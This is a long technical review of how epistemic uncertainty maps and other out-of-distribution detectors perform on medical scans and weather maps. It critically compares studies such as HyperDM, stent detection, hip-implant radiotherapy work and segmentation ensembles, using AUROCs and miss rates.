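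HyperDM can produce extra sets of weights without further training, which gives it a practical advantage over the ensemble. Each network added to the ensemble takes another 44 minutes to train, so 16 would take almost 12 hours even for these small images. Chan and colleagues therefore stopped at ten.

### A test with known noise

Before using real images, Chan and colleagues tested HyperDM on data whose noise they controlled. They generated points from x = sin(y) + noise, with y between −5 and 5, and trained the model to predict x from y. With 500 training points and noise variances of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the aleatoric estimates were 0.02, 0.05, 0.21 and 0.64. The smallest estimate is double the true value, but the estimates rise with the noise, as they should.

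For epistemic uncertainty, they fixed the noise variance at 0.01 and varied the amount of training data. They also trained a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range for each weight and draws new weights from those ranges for each prediction.

| Training points | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance, HyperDM | 0.000192 | 0.0000220 | 0.0000117 | 0.00000183 |
| Epistemic variance, Bayesian network | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
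| PSNR, HyperDM (dB) | 8.47 | 18.43 | 20.28 | 20.44 |
| PSNR, Bayesian network (dB) | 10.34 | 11.09 | 13.53 | 13.78 |

Both estimates fall as the data grows, as epistemic uncertainty should by definition. But they differ by a factor of about 470 at 100 points and more than 6,000 at 800, so a method can pass this test and still get the amount of uncertainty badly wrong. In slides about the work, Chan and colleagues write that their estimates "accurately predict the ground-truth uncertainty". That is roughly fair for the noise, but they write in the paper that the true epistemic uncertainty could not be quantified.

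Longer training, rather than more data, may also explain some of the fall in epistemic variance. Chan and colleagues trained every model for 500 passes through its data in batches of 32, so the model trained on 800 points received about 12,500 weight updates and the model trained on 100 points only about 2,000.

The accuracy figures raise a more serious doubt. With 100 points, HyperDM's PSNR was 8.47, worse than the Bayesian network's. Assuming a peak value of 1, this corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.14, and a larger peak value would make the error larger. Noise accounts for only 0.01 of this error, and the remainder, about 0.13, is nearly 700 times HyperDM's epistemic variance. The ten sets of weights must have produced nearly the same badly wrong curve. This was a clear case of too little data, yet the epistemic estimate, although higher than with more data, was far too small to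 indicate the size of the error.

### How much can one altered image show?

Chan and colleagues judged the anomaly maps by eye. They give no AUROC, no count of false alarms and no results for anomalies of different sizes or strengths. They show the hot spot in a figure but don't state its temperature or area. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 5%. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because a variance estimated from ten sets of weights is imprecise. A second set of ten networks might have marked the hot spot as cleanly as HyperDM did.

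A proper count of detections would have been feasible. Running HyperDM on each of the 200 held-out maps, with and without an inserted hot spot, would take about 21 hours at the reported speed and give an AUROC and a miss rate at 5% false alarms. Repeating the test with weaker and smaller hot spots would show which ones HyperDM misses.

The hot-spot test can show that the map reacts to a strange input, but not whether the forecast there was wrong. Nobody knows what the atmosphere would have done six hours after a patch of hot air suddenly appeared over Canada. The scan test doesn't have this limitation, because the correct reconstruction is the image with the metal inserted.

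Both anomalies were probably also easy to detect because their values were extreme. Suppose each set of weights multiplies a temperature anomaly by a slightly different factor. The differences between their predictions then grow in proportion to the anomaly, and the variance grows with its square, so a patch 30 K above normal gets 36 times the epistemic variance of one 5 K above normal. Real networks are more complicated, but in many of them, predictions from different sets of weights also diverge once values leave the training range. Metal would have a similar effect because it is much brighter than tissue on a CT scan. An anomaly with ordinary brightness but an unfamiliar shape, such as a tumour, might not increase the variance in this way.

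The simulated metal is also simpler than real metal. Chan and colleagues computed the measurement by summing the brightness along each X-ray's path and adding random noise. In a real scanner, metal absorbs low-energy X-rays more strongly than high-energy ones and can block a beam almost completely, which leaves bright and dark streaks across the image. The streaks might make a real implant easier to notice, since more of the image would look strange, but harder to locate.

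### Would a simpler check have found the hot spot?

Chan and colleagues compared their method only with other uncertainty methods. An obvious alternative, which needs no neural network, is to record the highest and lowest temperature at each pixel across the training maps and flag any pixel in a new map whose temperature falls outside that range. The discussion below is based on reasoning, not an experiment.

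The range check would have found the hot spot if it was warmer than anything those pixels had reached in ten Januaries, which seems likely for a patch meant to be unlike the training data. The check would also have marked the exact pixels, because it tests the input directly.

The check would need tuning to avoid false alarms. With 1,040 training maps, a new map from the same Januaries has about a 1 in 1,041 chance of setting a warm record at any given pixel, so maps would average about 16 records across their 16,384 pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to be warm together, so many maps would have no records and a few would have large patches of them. The check would have to require a minimum margin above the old record or a minimum patch size, chosen using held-out maps.

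An epistemic map could be more useful when every value is normal for its location but the combination is not. A patch at −10 °C might be within the January range for northern Quebec and still be implausible inside an air mass at −35 °C. A range check would miss this patch, but a network that has learned how temperatures vary together might detect it. Inserting such a patch would have been a better test of what the epistemic map adds.

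There is no exact equivalent for scans, because patients differ in shape and a given pixel may be lung in one and rib in another. But a brightness threshold on the poor input image might well find dense metal. The implant test, like the hot spot test, therefore doesn't show whether the uncertainty map detects anything that a method that needs much less computation would miss.

### Later tests with inserted anomalies

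No later study in weather forecasting seems to have repeated the hot-spot test. The closest repeat in medical imaging is a 2025 paper by Ekmekci and Cetin, who inserted two metal implants into one CT image and reconstructed it from 72 views with an ensemble of five generative adversarial networks. They also added random spikes to one MRI measurement, which cause a herringbone pattern over the image, and reconstructed the image with five networks of another type. The reconstructions contained visible artefacts in both cases, and the epistemic maps highlighted the artefacts as well as the abnormalities.

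Ekmekci and Cetin also show the epistemic maps for the same CT and MRI images without the abnormalities. This control is useful because epistemic uncertainty can be high around the spine even in an ordinary scan, so only the comparison shows how much the metal added. Their test extends the result to other kinds of generative model and to MRI, but it uses only one image of each kind, judged by eye.

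In *KLIP*, Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil (2026) measured detection on 100 healthy abdominal CT images. They made two altered copies of each image, one with a small star-shaped artefact and one with a realistic synthetic liver tumour, then simulated scans from 24 angles. Their score measures how strongly a scan's data pulls a single diffusion model away from the healthy images it was trained on. It is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In their one-dimensional example, this pull grows with the square of the measurement's distance from the average, so it too is higher for extreme values.

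Testing an anomaly detector only on easy insertions, such as the stars, can make it look much better than it is. Two existing detectors separated images with stars from healthy ones with AUROCs above 0.99, but scored about 0.50 on the tumours, no better than guessing. Both had the advantage of being given the true image instead of a 24-angle measurement.

The KLIP score's AUROC fell less, from 0.86 on stars to 0.78 on tumours. Kheirandish and colleagues had tuned its settings, such as the size of the image blocks it examines, on stars. When they tuned the settings on tumours instead, the AUROC rose to 0.87 for tumours and dropped to 0.68 for stars. A detector tuned on one kind of synthetic anomaly may therefore do worse on another, and a hospital can't know in advance which kind it will encounter. Kheirandish and colleagues also acknowledge that they used the same formula to simulate the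 scans and to reconstruct them, which removes a source of error that any real scanner would have.

Researchers can test whether an insertion looks real. *LesionStudio* (2026) describes a platform for emission tomography (scans that map a radioactive tracer in the body) and reports such a test. A physician found 26 of 30 inserted lesions, along with 29 natural ones. The physician's confidence scores distinguished the two kinds no better than chance (AUROC 0.49), although the 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.64 is wide. The spinal implants and the hot spot have had no comparable test.

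Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these studies, *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*. They inserted twelve types of lesion into chest CT images and simulated the measurements on a finer grid than the one used for reconstruction, to avoid making the task artificially easy. They also used brain MRI scans with real tumours outlined by experts, but simulated the incomplete measurements.

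They worry that a generative model trained mostly on normal images may remove a lesion from the reconstructed scan even when the measurements contain evidence of it. In a simple Gaussian version of the problem, suppose the variance of an image component among normal patients is r times the variance of its measurement noise. The model then shrinks any departure from normal to r/(1 + r) of its true size. The lesion loses a tenth of its contrast in that component when r is 9, and half when r is 1. Something as bright as metal would remain visible, but a faint tumour might not. If every set of weights removed the tumour in the same way, their average reconstructions would agree and the epistemic map would stay dark.

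Tricard and colleagues prevent some of this loss by keeping the reliably measured components at their measured values and letting the model fill in the rest. They then look for places where the reconstruction differs from an estimate of the same patient's healthy anatomy by more than the uncertainty would explain. Averaged over eight reconstruction methods, their correction raised the AUROC for brain tumours from 0.78 to 0.85. At one false mark per four image slices, the share of tumours found rose from 39% to 48%, with gains in all four size groups. When they set the thresholds using only healthy scans, as a clinic might have to, the share rose from 20% to 44%.

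More than half of the tumours went undetected even with the correction. These figures don't measure how well an epistemic map would do, because Tricard and colleagues use uncertainty in the opposite way, with a large spread among the reconstructions making a suspicious region *less* likely to trigger a detection. But they suggest how hard realistic anomalies can be to detect, and the hot-spot and implant tests lack comparable figures.

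## Does it reveal real implants in hospital scans?

Epistemic uncertainty often reveals real implants when the model has to produce a whole image, but the evidence comes from few patients. In October 2026, Ou and colleagues tested six kinds of uncertainty map on CT scans of patients with stents in the aorta. Five of the six separated slices with a stent from slices without one fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. The stents were in the patients during the scans, so the images include any distortion the metal caused, which the synthetic implants left out.

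### The stent test

Radiologists usually inject an iodine-based dye to make the inside of the aorta visible on CT. The dye pollutes wastewater, and doctors may withhold it from patients with weak kidneys. The diffusion model in *AortaDiff* (2025) generates a substitute for the scan made with dye, along with an outline of the channel blood flows through. *AortaDiff* left uncertainty to future work, and Ou and colleagues later computed uncertainty maps only from the generated scan.

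The model's training scans came from Oxford, and none showed a stent. The test set came from hospitals in Poland, Britain, Greece, Brazil and Belgium. It has 5,950 slices from 61 patients, and 1,575 of the slices, from 18 patients, contain stents. The slices without stents come from the same group of hospitals, so a detector can't succeed just by picking out scans from outside Oxford.

The last four columns of the table give the AUROC for each way of turning a map into a score.

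| Method | What varies | Time per case (s) | Mean | Maximum | 90th percentile | Highest local average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time augmentation | 400 altered inputs | 42 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Repeated sampling | 400 starting noises | 42 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 dropout patterns × 20 samples | 44 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Ensemble | 4 models × 100 samples | 44 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
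| HyperDM | 20 weight sets × 20 samples | 55 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| BayesDiff | Last-layer weights, one pass | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Test-time augmentation and repeated sampling have the two highest scores, but neither measures epistemic uncertainty. HyperDM, the only method clearly scored on its epistemic part, came last among the leading five in three of the four columns. A stent seems to make this model's output unstable whichever source of variation one measures. Someone who only wants to detect stents could therefore use the methods that need no extra training.

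The maximum and the highest local average did better than the mean for every method, as expected when the object fills only a small part of the slice. Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, compared such scores on ten datasets, from lung nodules to street scenes. They also found the plain average to be a poor default, but no alternative was best on every dataset. They therefore compute several scores for each map, learn which combinations occur among normal images, and flag any map whose combination is improbable. Because this method learns only from normal images, a hospital could set it up without any example scans of stents.

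For comparison, Ou and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour detector, which describes each slice by a network's internal features and measures its distance from the most similar training slices. Its AUROC was only 0.43–0.44, so it scored stent slices as slightly *more* similar to the training slices than the others were. It is therefore a weak baseline, and a brightness threshold inside the aorta would have been more informative, although calcium deposits in the vessel wall are bright too.

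### Does this clear dropout?

Dropout missed both the hot spot and the synthetic spinal implants, but on the hospital scans it beat HyperDM on all four scores, by 0.01 to 0.06. Ou and colleagues applied dropout only inside certain blocks of the network, so this result supports the view that the earlier failure came from applying it to every layer.

But the stent test doesn't show that dropout's *epistemic* map works, because Ou and colleagues seem to have scored a map of total uncertainty, which includes variation from the starting noise. Repeated sampling, which varies only the starting noise, did better than dropout on three of the four scores, so the dropout patterns may have added little or nothing to the detection.

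The two studies also measured different things. Chan and colleagues looked at whether the map marked the foreign object, while an AUROC for slices can be just as high when the map is bright in the wrong place. In the two stent cases that Ou and colleagues show, the uncertainty was concentrated where the generated anatomy differed from the real contrast scan, and was not necessarily highest on the stent. This makes sense if the model can mostly copy the metal from its input but has to predict how the blood channel looks next to it. Such a map could still show a radiologist which part of the image to distrust, but it would be less useful for finding the stent, and there is no count of how often the map would have marked it.

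### Eighteen patients

Neighbouring slices from one patient look much alike, so the 1,575 stent slices amount to far fewer than 1,575 independent tests. If each patient counted as one observation, in groups of 18 and 43, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.93. The comparison between methods is somewhat more reliable because they were all tested on the same slices, but AUROC differences of a few hundredths could easily change with another 18 patients.

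The maps may also have responded to something other than the metal. The patients with stents contributed about 88 stent slices each, and the average patient in the set has 98 slices. So most of the stent-free slices must come from other people, who have not had the same operation and may have differently shaped aortas. Ou and colleagues don't say how the 18 patients with stents were spread over the hospitals. Comparing slices with and without a stent from the same patient would remove most of this doubt.

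The selected cases may be easier or harder than those in routine practice. Ou and colleagues excluded patients whose aorta no automatic method could outline acceptably, and those whose two scans didn't line up well. These exclusions may have removed some of the scans that the metal distorted most. They also acknowledge studying only one task in one part of the body.

### Hip implants and radiotherapy applicators

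A smaller study avoids some of these problems. In *Towards Integrating Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation into the Radiotherapy Workflow*, Teichmann, Datar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to outline six organs on pelvic CT scans, so that radiation can be aimed away from the organs. They kept 13 patients with metal hip implants out of the training set and used them for testing, along with 12 patients who had a brachytherapy applicator, a device that places a radioactive source inside the body and pushes the organs out of shape.

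Their method works as follows:

1. Train eight networks, each on about half of the 679 training scans, and run each network four times with dropout, which gives 32 outlines per patient.
2. Compute the variance of the 32 predictions at each voxel, and filter out the thin bands at organ borders, where human annotators disagree anyway.
3. Add up the remaining variance for each organ, which gives six numbers per patient.
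4. Measure how far these six numbers lie from those of the training patients, allowing for their usual spread and correlation. For this comparison, only the networks that had not trained on a given patient score that patient.

These networks have no starting noise, so all the variance comes from differences between sets of weights. This variance is epistemic uncertainty as the decomposition defines it, unlike the dropout map in the stent test.

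The method flagged 12 of the 13 implant patients, 10 of the 12 applicator patients and 1 of 20 normal controls, with an overall AUROC of 0.95. In one implant patient, the ordinary model had outlined the head of the thigh bone incorrectly but with high confidence, and the uncertainty map was bright in just that area. Teichmann and colleagues set the threshold from a statistical table and the training data alone, without tuning it on the implants.

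These samples are small. Twelve detections out of 13 are compatible with a true detection rate from 64% to nearly 100%, and one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 25%. All the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, whose subsidiary sells the outlining software. Teichmann and colleagues didn't compare their method with others, but they called for such comparisons. The stent test has since provided one, though for a different task.

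Leynes, Ahn and colleagues (2021) had already used such an uncertainty map in *Attenuation Coefficient Estimation for PET/MRI With Bayesian Deep Learning Pseudo-CT*. A PET scanner locates a radioactive tracer, and measuring the tracer correctly requires knowing how much of its radiation the body absorbs. CT shows this but MRI doesn't, so a network generates a CT scan from the MRI. Metal leaves a black area in an MRI scan, and the network, trained on ten patients without implants, filled that area with air.

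Its dropout map showed high uncertainty at metal implants. In three patients, the standard deviation at the implant was above roughly 300 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), compared with at most about 160 in normal anatomy. Leynes and colleagues then made the reconstruction rely on the network where uncertainty was low and on the PET measurements where it was high. For six lesions level with an implant, the typical error in peak tracer uptake fell from 24% to 14%.

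The map was also bright at pockets of air in the bowel, at bone, and where the patient had moved, so it was not specific to metal. Bone gives almost no signal in this kind of MRI, so part of that uncertainty would remain however many patients the network trained on. The lack of specificity did little harm here, because the PET data can help wherever the network's uncertainty is high, but an implant alarm based on the same map would also go off for bowel gas.

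Later work still shows users a map. *TotalSynth* (2026), which presents a set of tools for generating whole-body CT scans, supplies one based on five networks and flipped copies of the input. Another response is to include implants in the training data. *Widening MR-only radiotherapy to patients with hip implants* recommends this where possible, and reports that a model trained only on implant-free patients became much less robust when implants appeared.

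### Disease the model has never seen

Unfamiliar tissue should be harder to detect than metal, since its brightness is often normal. In *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of Anatomy Segmentation for Anomaly Detection in Retinal OCT*, Seeböck, Orlando and colleagues (2019) tried to detect it with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image cross-sections of the retina. They trained a network on 198 scans of healthy eyes to label retinal layers, then used dropout to map the network's uncertainty in 26 eyes with late wet macular degeneration, in which fluid disrupts those layers.

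Marking every pixel whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold gave a Dice score of 0.55 against a specialist's outlines and covered about half of the diseased area. The uncertain pixels formed thin streaks along the layers, but the lesions are compact. Seeböck and colleagues therefore filled in any pixel that had marked pixels in at least three of the four directions around it, then repeated this with a stricter rule. The Dice score rose to 0.77, and to 0.79 when they first straightened the curved retina. With the same filling, the entropy of a single prediction reached only 0.61, so the disagreement between dropout patterns added information.

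The total marked area separated healthy eyes almost perfectly from eyes with any of four diseases. But most of the diseased eyes were conspicuous, advanced cases, and Seeböck and colleagues had chosen the threshold and dropout rate using five other eyes with wet macular degeneration, one of the four diseases. They say the method still needs to be tested on early disease. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) shows uncertainty maps that match the diseased regions in abnormal brains, but this is a visual comparison of a few examples.

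### Pacemakers, rulers and written labels

The results are much worse for classifiers, which give one diagnosis for the whole image. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained networks to recognise fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays of patients without medical devices, then tested whether X-rays with pacemakers could be detected as unusual. Dropout had an AUROC of 0.58, the same as the network's ordinary confidence score, and ensembles of three networks reached 0.60.

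Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested uncertainty measures on 250 photographs of skin lesions with a ruler in the picture and 228 breast ultrasound images with text written on them. Mutual information across 100 dropout runs, which measures a classifier's epistemic uncertainty, gave AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Ensembles did about the same. Anthony and Kamnitsas also edited the rulers and text out of the images and found that their presence could make a network more confident.

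Distances between internal features did better than uncertainty in both studies, with AUROCs of up to 0.77 for pacemakers and 0.81 for rulers. But the AUROCs depended heavily on the layer. At the last hidden layer, where researchers usually measure the distance, the AUROC for pacemakers was only 0.56–0.57.

The gap between classifiers and image models may exist because a classifier can ignore a pacemaker when deciding whether there is fluid in the chest. A model that has to draw or outline the anatomy around a piece of metal can't ignore it, so plausible versions of the model can produce different outputs. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by running both kinds of model on the same scans. The stent test, where the feature-based detector was the one that failed, is also a reason not to rank the two approaches in general.

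Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, have since improved the detection of pacemakers without using uncertainty. For each new image, they train a small network to distinguish it from the training images. The faster the network learns to do this, the more unusual the method rates the image. This takes between 40 seconds and four minutes per image. The AUROC for pacemakers was 0.84, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the method missed 60.5% of pacemakers. Ou and colleagues give no miss rate for stents. If the scores of both groups of slices followed bell curves of equal width, their best AUROC of 0.85 would mean missing about 57% of stent slices at the same false-alarm rate.

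## Does it detect scans from other scanners, patients and body regions?

Epistemic uncertainty is an unreliable way to detect scans from other scanners, patients and body regions, and how well it works depends heavily on the network's task. An ensemble that outlines only a tumour or lesion misses many scans that differ from its training data across the whole image, but one that also outlines the surrounding anatomy can do much better. Methods that measure how far a scan lies from the training data usually work better than uncertainty, though each also misses some kinds of scan.

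### The newest benchmarks

Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD from 14 datasets covering three classification tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue slides, naming the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by brain MRI. They compared 24 detectors, all of which work on an already trained network. Some flag images for which the network's output is uncertain. Others flag images whose internal features, the numbers the network computes before making a prediction, are unlike those of the training images.

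The table gives results for near-OOD images, such as tissue from other kinds of tumour. The last column is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, averaged over the three tasks.

| Detector | AUROC, cells | AUROC, instruments | AUROC, brains | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 12% |
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51% |
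| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 63% |
| Confidence of one network | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 92% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 92% |

Dropout did no better than the confidence of a single network, and both were close to guessing. For brain scans of another MRI type or from a withheld scanner, dropout's AUROC was 0.37, so the network tended to be more certain about them than about familiar scans. The surgical videos show how this can happen. In videos of robotic surgery on pigs, the instruments resembled graspers more than anything else in the training data. When the network labelled an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 94% on these videos and 79% on familiar ones.

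The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the training average, allowing for how much each feature usually varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image 2 above average on both is about 2 units from the average, because the features normally rise together. An image 2 above on one and 2 below on the other is about 9 units away, although its Euclidean distance from the average is the same.

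The many-layer version performed best by a wide margin, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may mislead. It weights the layers using examples of OOD images, which a hospital may not have. It also relies on early layers, which respond to edges and colours and therefore to a change of scanner. It almost perfectly separated tissue that differed in tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory, but did much worse when only the tumour type differed.

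A later detector has the same gap. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) uses models trained on medical images paired with text. Its detector was nearly perfect on OpenMIBOOD's brain scans, but its best AUROC on near-OOD tissue was 0.55, with a miss rate of 94%.

The shifts a network can reveal also depend on what it learned to classify. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) trained 160 networks on fetal ultrasound images, using eight uncertainty methods and four tasks. The tasks were to classify images by body part, scanner, image type and the mother's body mass index.

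On images from another hospital or from cheaper scanners in Africa, uncertainty from the scanner classifiers was the best detector for almost every method. For unfamiliar views from the original source, the body-part classifiers did best by far. The scanner classifiers narrowly won on unfamiliar views from the other hospital, perhaps because some of those images came from different probes. A hospital would normally use the uncertainty of the network it already runs, here the body-part classifier, and would get a weaker alarm for new scanners. (Wong and colleagues found the opposite ranking when the aim was to avoid wrong answers.)

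A further difficulty in segmentation is that a network can outline a convincing tumour where there is none. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) tested a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. They compared the network's confidence, the Mahalanobis distance and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) as ways to detect unfamiliar scans. They trained the forest on real examples of unfamiliar scans, and 20 normal and 20 unfamiliar scans were enough for good results. The forest's training data included no COVID-19 or breast cancer scans.

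| Share of scans missed at 5% false alarms | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cancer | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Healthy pancreas | 34% | 3% | 0% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 38% | 45% | 15% |
| Chest, COVID-19 negative | 49% | 59% | 26% |
| Chest, COVID-19 positive | 36% | 96% | 26% |
| Breast cancer | 35% | 10% | 10% |

The Mahalanobis distance detects scans of the wrong body part well but misses nearly every COVID-19 scan. The network's confidence performs more consistently as a detector, but never well. One reason is that the network's confidence is high inside a false tumour and low at its edge, just as it is for a real one. Confidence scores were lower on average for false tumours than for real ones, but the ranges overlapped.

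Pathology requires even finer distinctions, since tumours from different organs can look almost identical. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 40 existing detectors and their own, ZIO, on more than 14,700 slides. The familiar slides showed the two most common types of lung cancer. ZIO represents each type by averaging the features of one example slide with those of a written description, and flags slides that match neither type.

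ZIO missed 5% of brain cancers and 19% of pancreatic cancers from the same consortium as the lung slides, while the Mahalanobis distance missed 33% and 51%. The Mahalanobis distance also missed 53% of slides with a different stain, although that change is obvious to the eye. That figure rose to 94% when Kahya and colleagues computed features for small patches instead of whole slides. Results for a feature-distance detector therefore depend as much on the features as on the distance.

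None of these studies tests disagreement between separately trained networks as a detector. Gutbrod and colleagues included dropout but no ensemble, and the 40 detectors for pathology slides included neither. Wong and colleagues' ensemble was one network with several output heads. Segmentation research has a similar gap, since researchers typically validate uncertainty methods on in-distribution data, according to *VIDS-Seg* (2026).

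### Thirteen challenges for an ensemble

The clearest test of epistemic uncertainty maps on whole-scan shifts is still the 2023 study by Vasiliuk and colleagues. Their OOD score for a scan was the standard deviation of five networks' predictions, averaged over all its voxels. They tested this score on 13 challenges, six of them with simulated defects, across a lung-nodule task (CT) and a nerve-tumour task (MRI).

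The table compares the ensemble with three other methods, explained in the section below on competing detectors. Each figure is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. The averages cover all 13 challenges, including four not shown.

| Unfamiliar scans | Ensemble | Brightness histogram | Feature signature | Trained on artificial anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 51% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Liver CT | 93% | 51% | 13% | 56% |
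| Chest CT with COVID-19 | 58% | 54% | 75% | 51% |
| Chest CT, new scanners | 90% | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| Brain MRI with glioblastoma | 81% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Healthy brain MRI | 100% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Brain MRI, new scanner | 66% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Brain MRI, simulated spikes | 77% | 0% | 36% | 88% |
| Brain MRI, simulated motion | 88% | 0% | 58% | 73% |
| Average, CT | 68% | 43% | 42% | 36% |
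| Average, MRI | 81% | 8% | 21% | 41% |

The ensemble missed half the head scans, even though heads look very different from chests. It missed every healthy brain, and its AUROC of 0.16 means that it was usually less uncertain about healthy brains than about in-distribution test scans. The in-distribution scans all contained a tumour, and the networks disagreed about its edge, but they agreed on healthy brains because there was no tumour to outline. Checking whether the outlined volume was unusually small or large detected all the healthy brains.

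Every method failed to detect scans from new CT scanners. This is the most worrying result in the table, because the task was unchanged and the nodule outlines were much worse.

Adding more networks to the ensemble would probably not have helped. An earlier version of the study, *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (Frolova, Vasiliuk and colleagues, 2022), found no difference between ensembles of three, five and ten networks. Dropout's average miss rates in the later version were 67% and 80%, almost the same as the ensemble's, even though ensembles have a reputation for handling unfamiliar inputs better (*Lost in the Folds*, 2026).

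With only about 80 normal scans in the MRI test set, the threshold depends on the four with the highest scores, which makes the figures imprecise. But the gap between the ensemble and the histogram on MRI is far too large for this imprecision to explain.

*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) reports slightly more favourable results. Disagreement among three brain-tumour networks rose by 23% when the researchers simulated uneven brightness and by 31% when they blurred the scans, while the confidence of a single network barely changed. This shows that disagreement is sensitive to image quality, but an average rise of 31% may still be too small to identify individual degraded scans if disagreement varies a lot among normal scans. The study did not test a real change of scanner.

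### Why the average hides the shift

Most of a scan is background, where all the networks predict no nodule. The average uncertainty therefore depends mainly on the amount of outlined tissue and the size of the scan.

A chest scan might have 25 million voxels. Suppose the networks disagree only at the edges of the nodules they outline, with a standard deviation of 0.3 at each edge voxel. A nodule 10 mm across has about 200 edge voxels, so it adds about 60 to the scan's total standard deviation, or 0.0000024 to the average per voxel. A nodule 30 mm across has nine times as much edge and adds nine times as much. A normal scan with one 30 mm nodule would then score three times as high as an unfamiliar scan with three false 10 mm nodules.

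The liver scans fit this account. The network marked an average of 10 false nodules on each, about twice as many as on normal chest scans, yet the ensemble's average uncertainty did not detect 93% of the liver scans.

Averaging uncertainty over only the outlined area gives no score when the network outlines nothing, and it ignores anything strange elsewhere. Vasiliuk and colleagues tried it, and it made the ensemble and dropout worse at detection. If every patient should have a tumour, an empty outline can itself suggest that a scan is out-of-distribution. In Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's tests, the network outlined no tumour in about a third of the kidney and pancreas scans, but in fewer than 3 of 98 normal scans. Flagging all empty outlines cut the random forest's miss rate on COVID-19-negative scans from 26% to 20%.

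A more effective remedy is to train the networks to outline structures throughout the scan. In *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation*, Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) trained one ensemble to outline only multiple sclerosis lesions on brain MRI, and a second to also outline six regions that together fill the brain. Each ensemble had five networks, and they averaged its variance over the whole scan. They tested 14 shifts, seven of which appear below with their AUROCs.

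| Unfamiliar scans | Lesions only | Lesions and anatomy | Feature distance, lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals' scans (ISBI 2015) | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Other hospitals' scans (MSSEG-2) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Wrong MRI type, with contrast agent | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Skull not removed | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Brain tumours | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simulated uneven brightness | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
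| Slices missing at top and bottom | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

When the ensemble outlined only lesions, it detected scans of the wrong MRI type no better than chance, even though its lesion outlines on those scans had a Dice score of zero. Having it outline anatomy as well made detection perfect and did not change the quality of its lesion outlines on normal scans. Lambert and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on lesions discards information about the rest of the brain, and that outlining anatomy forces it to keep that information.

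The ensemble's failures in the Vasiliuk results therefore show only that epistemic uncertainty can miss whole-scan shifts when the task concerns a few hundred voxels, not that it is insensitive to such shifts. The difference in task may also help explain why Teichmann and colleagues had more success with hip implants, since their networks outlined six organs. The remedy requires someone to produce anatomical outlines for the training scans. The evidence for it is also limited so far, because Lambert and colleagues used 50 normal test scans and gave no miss rates, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the 13 challenges.

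### What the competing detectors respond to

The "feature signature" in the first of these two tables comes from Karimi and Gholipour (2020), in *Improving Calibration and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation*. A scan has too many features to compare directly with only tens of training scans, so they compress them:

1. Run the segmentation network and take its last set of features, which has 14 numbers for every voxel.
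2. Arrange these as a table with one row per voxel and 14 columns, and compute its 14 singular values. These measure how strongly the features extend along 14 independent directions.
3. Take the logarithm of each value and rescale the list to a length of 1, so that overall brightness matters less.
4. Find the training scan with the most similar list. The distance to it is the OOD score.

The signature describes the scan as a whole, so an unfamiliar organ can change it even when the network outlines nothing. In Karimi and Gholipour's tests on unfamiliar organs, the signature had an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.62 for dropout. For a network trained on newborns' brains and tested on fetal brains, the figures were 1.00 and 0.67. Their dropout score measured total uncertainty, so these comparisons don't isolate epistemic uncertainty.

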